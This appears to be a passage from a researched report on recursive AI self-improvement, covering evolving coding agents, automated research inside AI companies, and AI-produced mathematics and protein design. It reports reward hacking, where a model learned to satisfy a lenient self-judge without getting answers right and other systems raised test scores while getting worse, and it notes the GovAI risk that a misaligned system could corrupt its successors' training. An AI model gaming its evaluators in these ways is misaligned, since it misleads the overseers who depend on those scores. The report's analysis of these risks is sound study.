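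The improvements also carried over to a newer model and to a different benchmark. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released after the model used in the run, the evolved design solved 59.5 per cent of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19 per cent for the original design. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score. The agent evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5 per cent against the original's 20 per cent.

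The language model stayed frozen throughout, and people set the benchmarks, the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, the time limits and the number of rounds. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have brought further gains. A single run on SWE-bench already took about two weeks.

It is less clear whether the agents became better at improving agents. Zhang and colleagues assume that they did, because modifying an agent is a coding task. That is reasonable for writing the code, but choosing which feature to add is closer to research judgement than to fixing a fault. The comparison with a fixed improver also suggests that the agents got better at improving agents, but it does not isolate the effect, because after a few rounds the two improvers are working on different agents.

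Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, recommend a "swap test" to check whether an improver has got better. An earlier and a later version of the improver each start from the same agent with the same budget, and the experimenter compares the agents they produce. A single swap test could show that the later version is better, but not that the gains are growing.

### Research agents in a loop

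In 2026, several groups applied the same idea to machine-learning research. The simplest version is AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch loop, which *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes as running 700 experiments on his own training code. Karpathy supplied both the training script that the loop changed and the single performance measure it used to judge the results.

AIDE² is more ambitious because it rewrites the research agent itself. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* reports an eight-day run without human intervention, in which the agent proposed changes to its own code, tested the modified versions on AI research tasks, and kept those that did best on hidden evaluations. It found seven successive improvements, including a new search strategy and better ways of managing its memory. On four benchmarks not used in the selection, including one in weather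 forecasting, the best version matched or beat a strong human-designed research agent.

This is good evidence that a loop can improve a research tool in ways that carry over to new problems, but weak evidence of acceleration. Seven improvements are too few to show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, and the test of whether the improved tool was better than its predecessor at making further improvements was inconclusive.

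*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) reports a smaller experiment on how far the evidence for self-improvement extends. A frozen language model controlled a simulated robot, and the agent could change only the text that the model reads. The changes helped across tasks. One change to the method of improvement also passed its test, but its advantage did not clearly hold up over repeated runs. The new instructions failed a safety criterion set in advance, because the robot touched the table in two test episodes and in none with the original method. The agent was allowed a fixed number of requests, and it mainly learned to use fewer of them.

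| System | What changes | What selects | What people fixed | Did gains level off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Programs for a set problem | Evaluator written by the user | Goal, test, models, computing power | Often, in short runs of similar systems |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | Coding benchmarks | Model, tests, selection rules, 80 rounds | Open, as the run ended first |
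| Autoresearch | A training script | One performance measure | Script, measure | Unclear |
| AIDE² | The agent's own code | Hidden evaluations | Tasks and evaluations | Too few steps to tell |
| Robot agent | Text that the model reads | Tests in simulation | Model, request budget, criteria | Better self-improvement not established |

These experiments are more careful than most. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Only 60 per cent tested the result on tasks not used for selection, and 22 per cent checked the outcomes of at least two repeats of the whole loop. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure, four compared an earlier and a later procedure from the same starting point with the same budget. Typically, then, these studies claim a better product but offer little evidence about the improvement process.

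### "The Last AI Built by Humans"

In October 2026, Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* drew wide attention to a Chinese paper called "The Last AI Built by Humans". The paper is a roadmap and a classification of other people's research, though its title suggests a finished system. According to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026), thirty-five researchers, some from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, define five levels. At Level 1, AI carries out upgrades that people designed. At Level 2, it finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them. At Level 3, it also controls what it learns next, and at Level 4, it also controls how it adapts once in use. At Level 5, it can redesign the improvement process itself.

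The researchers placed 491 papers on this scale. About three-quarters were at Levels 1 and 2, and 5.9 per cent, or about 29 papers, were at Level 5. Even at Level 5, people may still control the last four items on the checklist by setting the objectives, protecting the tests, granting resources and vetoing releases. The levels describe what a system can change, not whether the changes help. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026), which summarises a matching five-part scale by Duan and colleagues, notes that they separate "structural" from "effective" recursion because permission to edit the improvement process does not make the edits good.

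A researcher who spoke to Der Spiegel (2026) set a stricter standard. A truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would work out the smaller tasks itself, whereas people still decide which part of the code AI should improve.

### Three forms of recursive improvement

The experiments above mostly pass on improvements through code. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out two other ways improvements can build on each other, and compare all three to the ways human abilities have grown.

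Genetic improvement changes the instructions for building a system, such as its code, training method or chip design. Human genes change slowly, but an AI system can rewrite code in minutes, so genetic improvement could matter much more for machines than it has for people since our species began.

**Memetic** improvement, named after memes, or ideas that people pass on, works through accumulated data and tools. A proof, a simulator or a page of notes saves later effort for anyone who can use it. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, improved this way while its design stayed the same. It searched for better moves than its first guesses, then trained on the results, so its next search started from better guesses. Companies can do something similar by training a language model on the best results of its predecessor's long reasoning.

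**Cooperative** improvement comes from division of labour. Specialists work more efficiently, which frees resources to support a larger group with room for more specialists. Genewein and colleagues remark that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for food, even with every earlier textbook available. Improvement is cooperative only if the growth comes from what specialisation saves, so adding more agents to a task is not enough. This form has the least evidence, because specialisation in present groups of AI agents is often superficial and the gains often come from working in parallel.

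An agent with a frozen model can still build up better tools and notes, but it cannot train what it has learned into the model. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept its model frozen, so it tested a restricted form of inheritance. A system that also retrained its model might get further, or it might entrench its mistakes further.

### The evaluation problem

Selection can be no better than the test that drives it, and the simplest problem is that an agent can score well by luck. Suppose that 80 agents each have a 20 per cent chance of solving any given task. If each takes a test of 50 tasks, the best of them will on average score about 35 per cent. An experimenter who looked only at the winner would report a large improvement where there was none.

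The Darwin Gödel Machine's results on Polyglot show how much scores on the tasks used during a run can overstate improvement. On those 50 tasks, the best agent scored 38 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for the original. On the full benchmark, the figures were 30.7 and 14.2 per cent. Nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared, but the result is still convincing because the rest remained. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which up to 20.7 per cent of the changes accepted under existing methods were false improvements, and a stricter acceptance rule reduced this to zero.

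A system can also raise its test score without getting better at the task. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored contest programs on private tests that the systems had never seen. On one problem, the ShinkaEvolve system had raised its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private test. Another system gained 1,606 points on the same problem, so the problem alone does not explain the loss.

The clearest case of exploitation that Chen and colleagues describe is a self-play experiment in which a model judged its own answers. The judge accepted more of them as training went on, but accuracy against a hidden answer key did not change. The model had learned to satisfy the judge, which requires no intention to cheat, because selection favours whatever raises the score and persuading a lenient judge was easier than getting more answers right.

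Hidden tests are a good defence, but each use of a hidden test to choose between versions reveals a little about it. Later versions can then overfit to the test, though the effect may be modest in practice. Chen and colleagues note that studies of ImageNet and Kaggle, two heavily used sources of machine-learning tests, found less of this overfitting than worst-case theory predicts.

Genewein and colleagues consider it harder to find a test of *general* ability that still works once machines surpass people. A computer can count multiplications or run a program's tests at any level of skill, but it can't as easily judge whether a new research programme is worth ten years of work, and people may be unable to judge that either. AI systems could help to write and mark such tests, but if they share the blind spots of the systems under test, selection will preserve those blind spots. Unless evaluation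 improves as fast as the machines do, recursive improvement might stall, or the machines might get worse while their scores rise.

### Open-ended evolution

Biological evolution has kept producing new kinds of organism for billions of years. Researchers in artificial life, who study lifelike processes in computers, call this open-endedness, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces current work on self-improving agents to their attempts to reproduce it. In nature, organisms are part of one another's surroundings, so each new species changes what it takes for the others to survive, without anyone setting a test.

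The experiments with AI agents use one part of this, the archive of imperfect ancestors, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison run suggests that it helps. But their tests stay fixed and scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so gains must eventually level off, whether or not the system can still produce new ideas. Neither a rising score nor a flat one can therefore establish whether evolution is open-ended.

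Zhang and colleagues suggest evolving the tasks along with the agents. This would remove the ceiling and make the agents' evolution more autonomous, but it would also make progress harder to verify. If the system chooses its own tasks, an observer needs independent evidence that the later tasks are harder or more worthwhile. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* mentions newer systems, such as Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. People had previously fixed that procedure, but letting the system edit it doesn't make progress easier to verify.

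Machines can already evolve programs, including the programs that do the evolving, and some of the gains carry over to new tasks. The experiments do not show that the process would continue without people, because people trained the underlying models, chose the goals and paid for a limited run. A more informative experiment would let the system train its own successor models, get new tests from outsiders, repeat the whole process several times and run swap tests regularly. If later improvers won the swap tests by growing margins, that would be evidence of compounding. The experiment would be expensive, since the Darwin Gödel Machine needed two weeks for one run that trained no model at all.

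## Records of automation inside AI companies

In most of these experiments, the language model that proposed the changes stayed frozen. AI companies constantly retrain their models and use each generation to help build the next, so their records describe a larger loop, though one that still includes people. A paper published on 28 September 2026 brings much of this evidence together. Its first author is Alan Chan of GovAI, and the co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. According to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, the paper came out through the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, and the authors wrote in a personal capacity.

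The GovAI paper cites two figures from Anthropic. AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Clark co-wrote the Anthropic publication that contains the first figure, so the paper does not independently confirm the company's numbers.

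### How Anthropic measured the two shares

The code figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and is the share of lines merged into production, or accepted into the company's working software, that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have said 90 per cent or more, but they were also counting scripts and experimental code. The lower production figure is a conservative estimate because the tracking misses some of Claude's work and other software generated some of the remaining lines.

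Anthropic also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If a fifth of that code was not Claude's, that fifth would be 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers are hardly typing more than they used to, so much of that fifth is probably untracked or automatically generated code. The calculation also shows that Claude's share can rise because Claude adds code, even if it replaces none that people would have written.

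The 26 per cent figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method:

1. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026.
2. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail.
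3. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed.
4. A separate Claude judge rated the automation on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement.

At AL4, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise. By August, 26 per cent of the work had reached this level. None had reached AL5, but more than 90 per cent had reached at least the level where people and AI collaborate.

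The index rises when a task reaches AL4. If many tasks were just below AL4 in the spring, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved a quarter of the work up to that level. The rise from 1 to 26 per cent is good evidence that people are less involved in the work, but it does not mean that AI became 26 times as useful. Claude's judge may also miss the same problems that Claude misses, which Anthropic could check by asking staff to rate a random sample of the same tasks.

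The supervision is light. According to IT之家, a monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and people review about 50 of them. Another system checks actions before agents take them, and in August it blocked about 0.002 per cent of more than a billion decisions.

### The ceiling set by the unautomated steps

The share of work automated differs from the resulting speed-up. Suppose machines take over a share *p* of the working time and do their part instantly. The remaining 1 − *p* takes as long as before, so the whole runs 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The last column of the table assumes instead that the machines' part takes a quarter of its original time, perhaps because experiments have to run.

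| Share of working time automated | Speed-up if that part takes no time | Speed-up if it takes a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 | 1.24 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.1 |
| 99% | 100 | 3.9 |

Neither of Anthropic's figures is a share of working time. If writing code took up half of a researcher's day and Claude now did 80 per cent of that coding instantly, 40 per cent of the day would be free and the researcher would work 1.67 times as fast, not five times. The 26 per cent figure could understate the speed-up, because AI also saves time on tasks that people still lead. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly, halved the time for another 64 per cent and left the last 10 per cent unchanged, the work would run 2.4 times as fast.

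The remaining steps can also take longer. Anthropic says human code review became a bottleneck as staff produced more code. It now has an automated reviewer read every proposed change. In a retrospective test, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's chatbot website, which is useful but far from enough to replace human checking.

### How new kinds of work could break the ceiling

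Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but Anthropic's eightfold rise in code suggests that the mix has changed. If coding used to take half the time and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding would only let researchers finish twice as many projects, with twice as much code. An eightfold rise is impossible under those assumptions, so either the mix has changed or many of the extra lines do little.

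Changing the mix of work can help if quick work replaces slow work. A researcher who used to spend a week deciding which of ten experiments to run can ask Claude to write all ten, if there are enough chips to run them. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, models this substitution. If code and everything else have equal weight, research output rises with the square root of the amount of code, so eight times as much code gives 2.8 times the output. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, though some colleagues disagree.

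This conclusion assumes that the new lines are worth as much as the old ones. In an early METR trial that Kwa discusses, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI, with a wide margin of error. Correcting for this reduces the rise in lines from eightfold to about 4.4-fold, and the productivity gain to a factor of 2.1. The gain would be smaller still if some of the new code is of little use.

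AI also makes some previously neglected jobs worth doing. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's software by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic had not assigned anyone to the work, which suggests it did not think the fixes were worth four years of an engineer's time. Counting them as four years of extra output therefore probably overstates the gain, though they were worth at least the effort of supervising Claude.

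A third possibility is that AI does a step better and not just faster, which limits on speed would not rule out. In one experiment, Anthropic tested whether a weaker AI model could supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential. Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about 18,000 dollars. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

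Humans still make most of the decisions about what to work on, and the evidence that AI is taking over this job is mixed. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A Claude judge, which was shown how each session ended, compared their suggestions with what the researcher did. It rated the suggestion from Anthropic's best model in April 2026 as better 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model in November 2025. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions as better only about 20 per cent of the time.

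### What developers and researchers produce

Programmers outside the leading AI companies are also producing far more code. Anthropic notes that GitHub, where people build most of the world's software, recorded about one billion commits (saved changes to code) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year. The amount of useful software people were getting very probably did not grow 14-fold.

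The apparent gain from AI depends heavily on where one measures output. If a firm orders its developers to double their number of code changes with AI, they could do so by splitting each change in two, so a doubled count would be weak evidence that they had done more work. Or suppose developers write three times as much code but release only 1.5 times as many programs. The extra code in each release might make it better. But if the gain shrank further with each step towards something that users wanted, the steps after coding would probably have become the bottleneck.

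Research output is hard to count, so companies mostly ask their staff how much AI helps. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research employees, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) asked technical workers about both speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, while estimates of the gain in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew that people had badly misjudged this before. In the trial that Kwa discusses, developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them about 20 per cent slower.

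Such a trial would now be hard to repeat. METR (2026) pays developers 50 dollars an hour to do tasks of their own choosing, with AI allowed on only half of them. Many developers decline to take part because they don't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of those who do take part hold back tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore misses the people and tasks that gain most. The surveys probably overstate the benefit and the trials now probably understate it, so the true figure could lie anywhere in a wide range.

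Research as a whole speeds up less than the researchers do, because faster researchers don't get more chips. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that doubling the pace of AI progress would require staff to work about five times as fast. Anthropic's estimate implied that they would have to work about 40 times as fast. If progress rises as a constant power of the speed of labour, a survey answer of a fourfold gain would imply that progress is 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's guess and 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate.

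In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* described a test of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch's own research. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. An assistant can be extremely useful without meeting that standard, but a company that relied on one alone would notice that its work fell short.

### The pace of progress at Anthropic

A more direct approach is to measure how fast the models themselves improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI. METR's staff studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees over eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the main results. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch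 Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable analyses of the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, the result covers mainly well-specified tasks, which companies can most easily train their models on.

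Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private. It said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

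The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI must plausibly be the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed it, though it agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. The estimates are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a policy that depends on the difference gives a company room to choose the answer it prefers.

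### The case for an explosion and the four frictions

The GovAI paper argues that automation could soon go much further. On its reading of METR's data, the length of task that AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continued, research projects of several months would be within reach by mid-2028. Claude Mythos Preview managed tasks of at least 16 hours in April 2026, and even doubling every four months would raise that to about nine months of full-time work by mid-2028. The older trend of doubling every seven months would give only about five weeks. But the measure counts a task as within reach if AI succeeds half the time, and 16 hours was already near the limit of what METR's tests could measure.

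The GovAI paper estimates that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and that a day of research takes roughly half a million. Once machines match expert researchers, that output would equal the work of 20 million researchers, though this figure could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The paper then applies the Jones model with average estimates from three areas of AI research, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76 per cent as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months.

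The value of λ is suspicious, because crowding should keep it at or below 1. At 1.40, twice as many researchers would make 2.6 times as many discoveries. If λ is lowered to 1 and the ratio λ/β stays the same, the same acceleration takes about 23 months. The ratio is also uncertain, since the 90 per cent intervals for two of the three areas include values below 1, at which progress would slow.

The paper gives four reasons why an explosion may not come. Three also appear in the mathematical models: diminishing returns, limits on chips and data, and slow training runs. The paper adds that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the present pace after 2028. The fourth is that some tasks may be hard to automate, and nobody has good data on which ones or how much they would slow the rest.

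The paper argues that automation could overcome all four, but calls its evidence preliminary and partly indirect. It also accepts that productivity gains have not yet reached the level an explosion would need, which agrees with the estimate of 9 per cent per index point, below the threshold of 15.

They nevertheless see three serious risks. The first is that AI capabilities could outrun society's ability to adapt. AI could speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to make and distribute a vaccine. The second is a loss of human control, as people take less part in research and lose the expertise to notice problems. A misaligned system could then corrupt the training of its successors. The third is the erosion of checks on power, since a state or company with a modest lead might turn it into a decisive one. The GovAI paper adds that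 these effects could be milder if machines became superhuman only in narrow fields at first, or if experiments and supply chains held back new technology.

It recommends that governments get a clear view of automation inside companies, develop ways to steer and pace it, and prepare institutions for rapid change. To provide that view, companies would have to report how much of their research AI performs, how fast algorithms improve, how they supervise their systems, and what goes wrong. It also suggests placing independent auditors inside some companies.

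### A feedback loop or ordinary tools

*When AI Builds AI* (2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes two ways to interpret facts like these. The first is that AI has begun a feedback loop in which each generation speeds up the creation of the next. The second is that AI is a powerful but ordinary tool, like the chips that have long helped engineers design better chips without anyone expecting the engineers to become unnecessary. In *Scientific American*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa interpreted Anthropic's evidence the second way and expected AI simply to keep progressing, perhaps faster.

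Under both readings, AI will write most of the code and lead more of the work. Even a doubling of the pace is consistent with both, because a good tool can raise the pace once without making it keep rising.

The blogger nostalgebraist proposes a specific version of this on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, pointing out that OpenAI's pace of progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Coding agents were then too weak to have caused the doubling, and the pace stayed roughly constant afterwards. Anthropic's doubling in late 2025 looks similar, so it may be the same one-time gain arriving later. METR itself thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the late 2025 acceleration. Nostalgebraist's explanation is plausible, but the data are sparse, and the two companies' accelerations could have different causes.

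The two readings do make different predictions about figures that companies could publish:

| Figure | If there is a strong feedback loop | If AI is an ordinary tool |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress, adjusted for staff and chips | Keeps rising from one generation to the next | Rises once, then levels off |
| Time to reach a fixed research result, with teams randomly given an older or newer model | Falls by a similar or growing percentage with each model | Falls by less each time |
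| Hours that people spend on choosing, checking and correcting | Fall for each result | Stay the same or grow |
| Computing power needed to train a model to a fixed standard | Falls faster each year, with research inputs held equal | Falls at a steady or slowing rate |

The first row could soon provide a test of the one-time explanation. If Anthropic's pace stays near twice the old rate through 2027, that explanation will look much stronger. If the pace doubles again without a matching rise in staff or chips, the explanation will be hard to defend. The GovAI paper also asks companies how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. The answers would help show whether chips had become the bottleneck.

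Anthropic told METR that its redactions removed information that could help other developers. That is a reasonable reason to withhold a training method, but a much weaker one to withhold a growth rate or a count of hours, since a competitor would learn from those figures how fast Anthropic was progressing but not how it was doing so.

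## Autonomous research in mathematics and the natural sciences

AI companies can test most of their ideas on a computer, so their records may be a poor guide to sciences that depend on laboratories, telescopes or patients. Research in any field has five steps: choosing the question, devising an approach, carrying it out, checking the result, and deciding what to do next. Fully autonomous research would require machines to do all five. In mathematics, machines can now do much of the middle three steps at the highest level. Checking is much harder to automate when a result needs a physical test.

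### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns a function that encodes the prime numbers. If it is true, the count of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. He published it only in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) gives its length as 17 million lines, probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

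Alpöge chose the question, which he had wanted to answer since he was a student, and he and Claude devised an approach together. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) traces the argument to Stepanov's method, which proved a similar statement about certain curves by using polynomials with heavily repeated roots. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated root. Alpöge was combining two ideas that worked on a simpler problem, and he steered Claude to a setting where they might work on the real one. Claude then suggested replacing the repeated roots with a long chain of "theta lifts", which carry functions from one system of symmetries to another. Alpöge wrote in his announcement that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

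The work took about six weeks. Its timeline begins on 6 October with one of its starting points, a determinant that OpenAI, a rival company, had just announced. Claude seems to have carried out most of the work. The code contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and Alpöge says he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

Computers did the checking, though people organised it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day on four grounds:

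1. The statement is right. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, already contained a definition of the hypothesis that experts had vetted.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same raw proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a subtly different one. Two independent tools compared the final theorem with Mathlib's definition and found that they matched.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written separately in different programming languages, accepted it. For two of them there is a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

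Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. The checks are not circular, because Claude Code only ran the checkers, which apply fixed logical rules regardless of who wrote the proof.

People decided what to do next. Alpöge plans to simplify and explain the argument, and a shorter version, at 76,000 lines, appeared five days after the first. Rubinstein, who checked both versions, is writing a guide for human readers with the help of three companies' AI systems. His draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. When Maier wrote a day later, nobody could explain the whole proof.

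The proof is very strong evidence that a machine can supply a decisive idea and work it out. It is weaker evidence of autonomy, because Alpöge guided the search, and few people could have done so. In an earlier attempt with less direction, according to Anthropic, its staff asked Claude to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it found a new result, offered to write it up, and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. Alpöge and a colleague then examined the result. Claude therefore took over part of the last step, and arguably part of the first, since nobody had asked for this result. It is unclear from this comparison how much Alpöge's guidance mattered in November, because AI progressed during the several months between the two attempts.

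### Hundreds of results from single prompts

OpenAI needed much less human guidance for the 372 mathematical results it released on 6 October 2026. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that almost all came from a single agent given a single prompt. OpenAI chose the problems and decided what to publish, and the AI chose the approach and carried it out.

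*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to its model, which fully solved only about 234, or 6 per cent. These made up 63 per cent of the model's 372 results, and another 27 per cent solved special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 per cent of the results. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

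A 6 per cent success rate is still very useful when attempts are cheap. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took about three hours of computing, at a very rough cost of 100 to 1,000 dollars. If failures cost as much as successes, the price per result rises about 11-fold, to between 1,100 and 11,000 dollars, which is still less than a mathematician's salary for the months or years such a problem might take. It also matters that a computer can reject bad proofs, because a person who spent a week checking each of the 4,000 attempts would need about 80 years.

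Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for any of these results, but he has no doubt that some uses would follow if mathematicians understood the new ideas. The last step of the research, working out what to do with the results, has therefore hardly begun.

### What a count of solved problems can show

By December, enough open problems had been solved to measure the increase. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. The count therefore does not support the idea that AI mostly finds counterexamples because it can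 search through huge numbers of candidates.

Thirty-two problems in six months is 16 times the record annual pace. This huge jump shows that something has changed, but one total for one period does not give a growth rate. The list is also too short to show exponential growth for long. It has at most 68 problems left, and fewer after subtracting those solved earlier. At a constant pace they would run out within about 13 months. If the pace doubled every six months, nearly all of them would be solved in the next half-year. Either way, the number of new solutions would then drop to zero, however capable the machines had become. The pace might slow even before that, because the easier problems tend to be solved first.

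Counting announcements is a worse measure of progress. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances by an unreleased model on 1 August. The 372 results came 66 days later. These figures imply a doubling about every 13 days, but that is not the growth rate of mathematics, because the company chose what to attempt and when to release it. Counting the volume of work would be no better, since the Riemann proof shrank by more than 99 per cent in five days without losing its main result.

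A better series would use a fresh sample of problems every few months, with difficulty kept as constant as possible. Each system would get the same budget, and the record would include every failure. Researchers could then track the cost of solving a fixed share of each sample, such as a tenth. If that cost halved every six months for several years, the productivity of research on such problems would be growing exponentially. Useful knowledge might still grow at a different rate, because ten times as many solutions need not be ten times as valuable.

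Two existing lists have some of the right features. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a set of open problems sorted into tiers of significance based on mathematicians' opinions, so that a minor result does not count the same as a major one. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by having language models compare them in pairs. It has dated editions, and solved problems keep their original ranks. Such a list can avoid running out if new problems replace solved ones. But a steady count of solved problems could then hide rapid improvement if the replacements are harder, or a slowdown if they are easier.

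### Protein design

Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". One can definitely test whether a protein binds to its target, but computation alone is not enough, because someone has to make the protein and measure its binding.

In November, OpenAI (2026) reported a laboratory test of proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. Biologists normally use specialised models for this work, but GPT-6.2 is a general-purpose model that designed the proteins by reasoning and writing code. People set the targets, and specialised models still helped to supply the sequences and choose candidates. The proteins showed evidence of binding across five targets. About 11 per cent of the designs bound, according to UA.News (2026), in *OpenAI says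 11% of protein designs bound to targets*.

If every design has an 11 per cent chance of success, testing 20 gives a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. Laboratories can easily test 20 proteins, so this rate is useful. But it is an average, and rates can differ widely between targets. For a difficult target with a rate of 2 per cent, testing 20 designs would give only a one in three chance of at least one success. The specialised system BindCraft, which Pacesa and colleagues described in 2025, had success rates between 10 and 100 per cent depending on the target. GPT-6.2's result is therefore more impressive for its generality than for its efficiency. Binding is also only an early requirement for a medicine, which has to be safe and effective in the body.

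### Systems that propose hypotheses and write papers

Google's AI co-scientist is built to help with the second step. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025) describes how a scientist states a research goal in ordinary language and AI agents generate hypotheses. Other agents criticise the hypotheses and debate them in pairs, giving each a rating like a chess player's. The system then refines the highest-rated hypotheses and repeats the process. People choose the goal, select the hypotheses worth testing and do the experiments.

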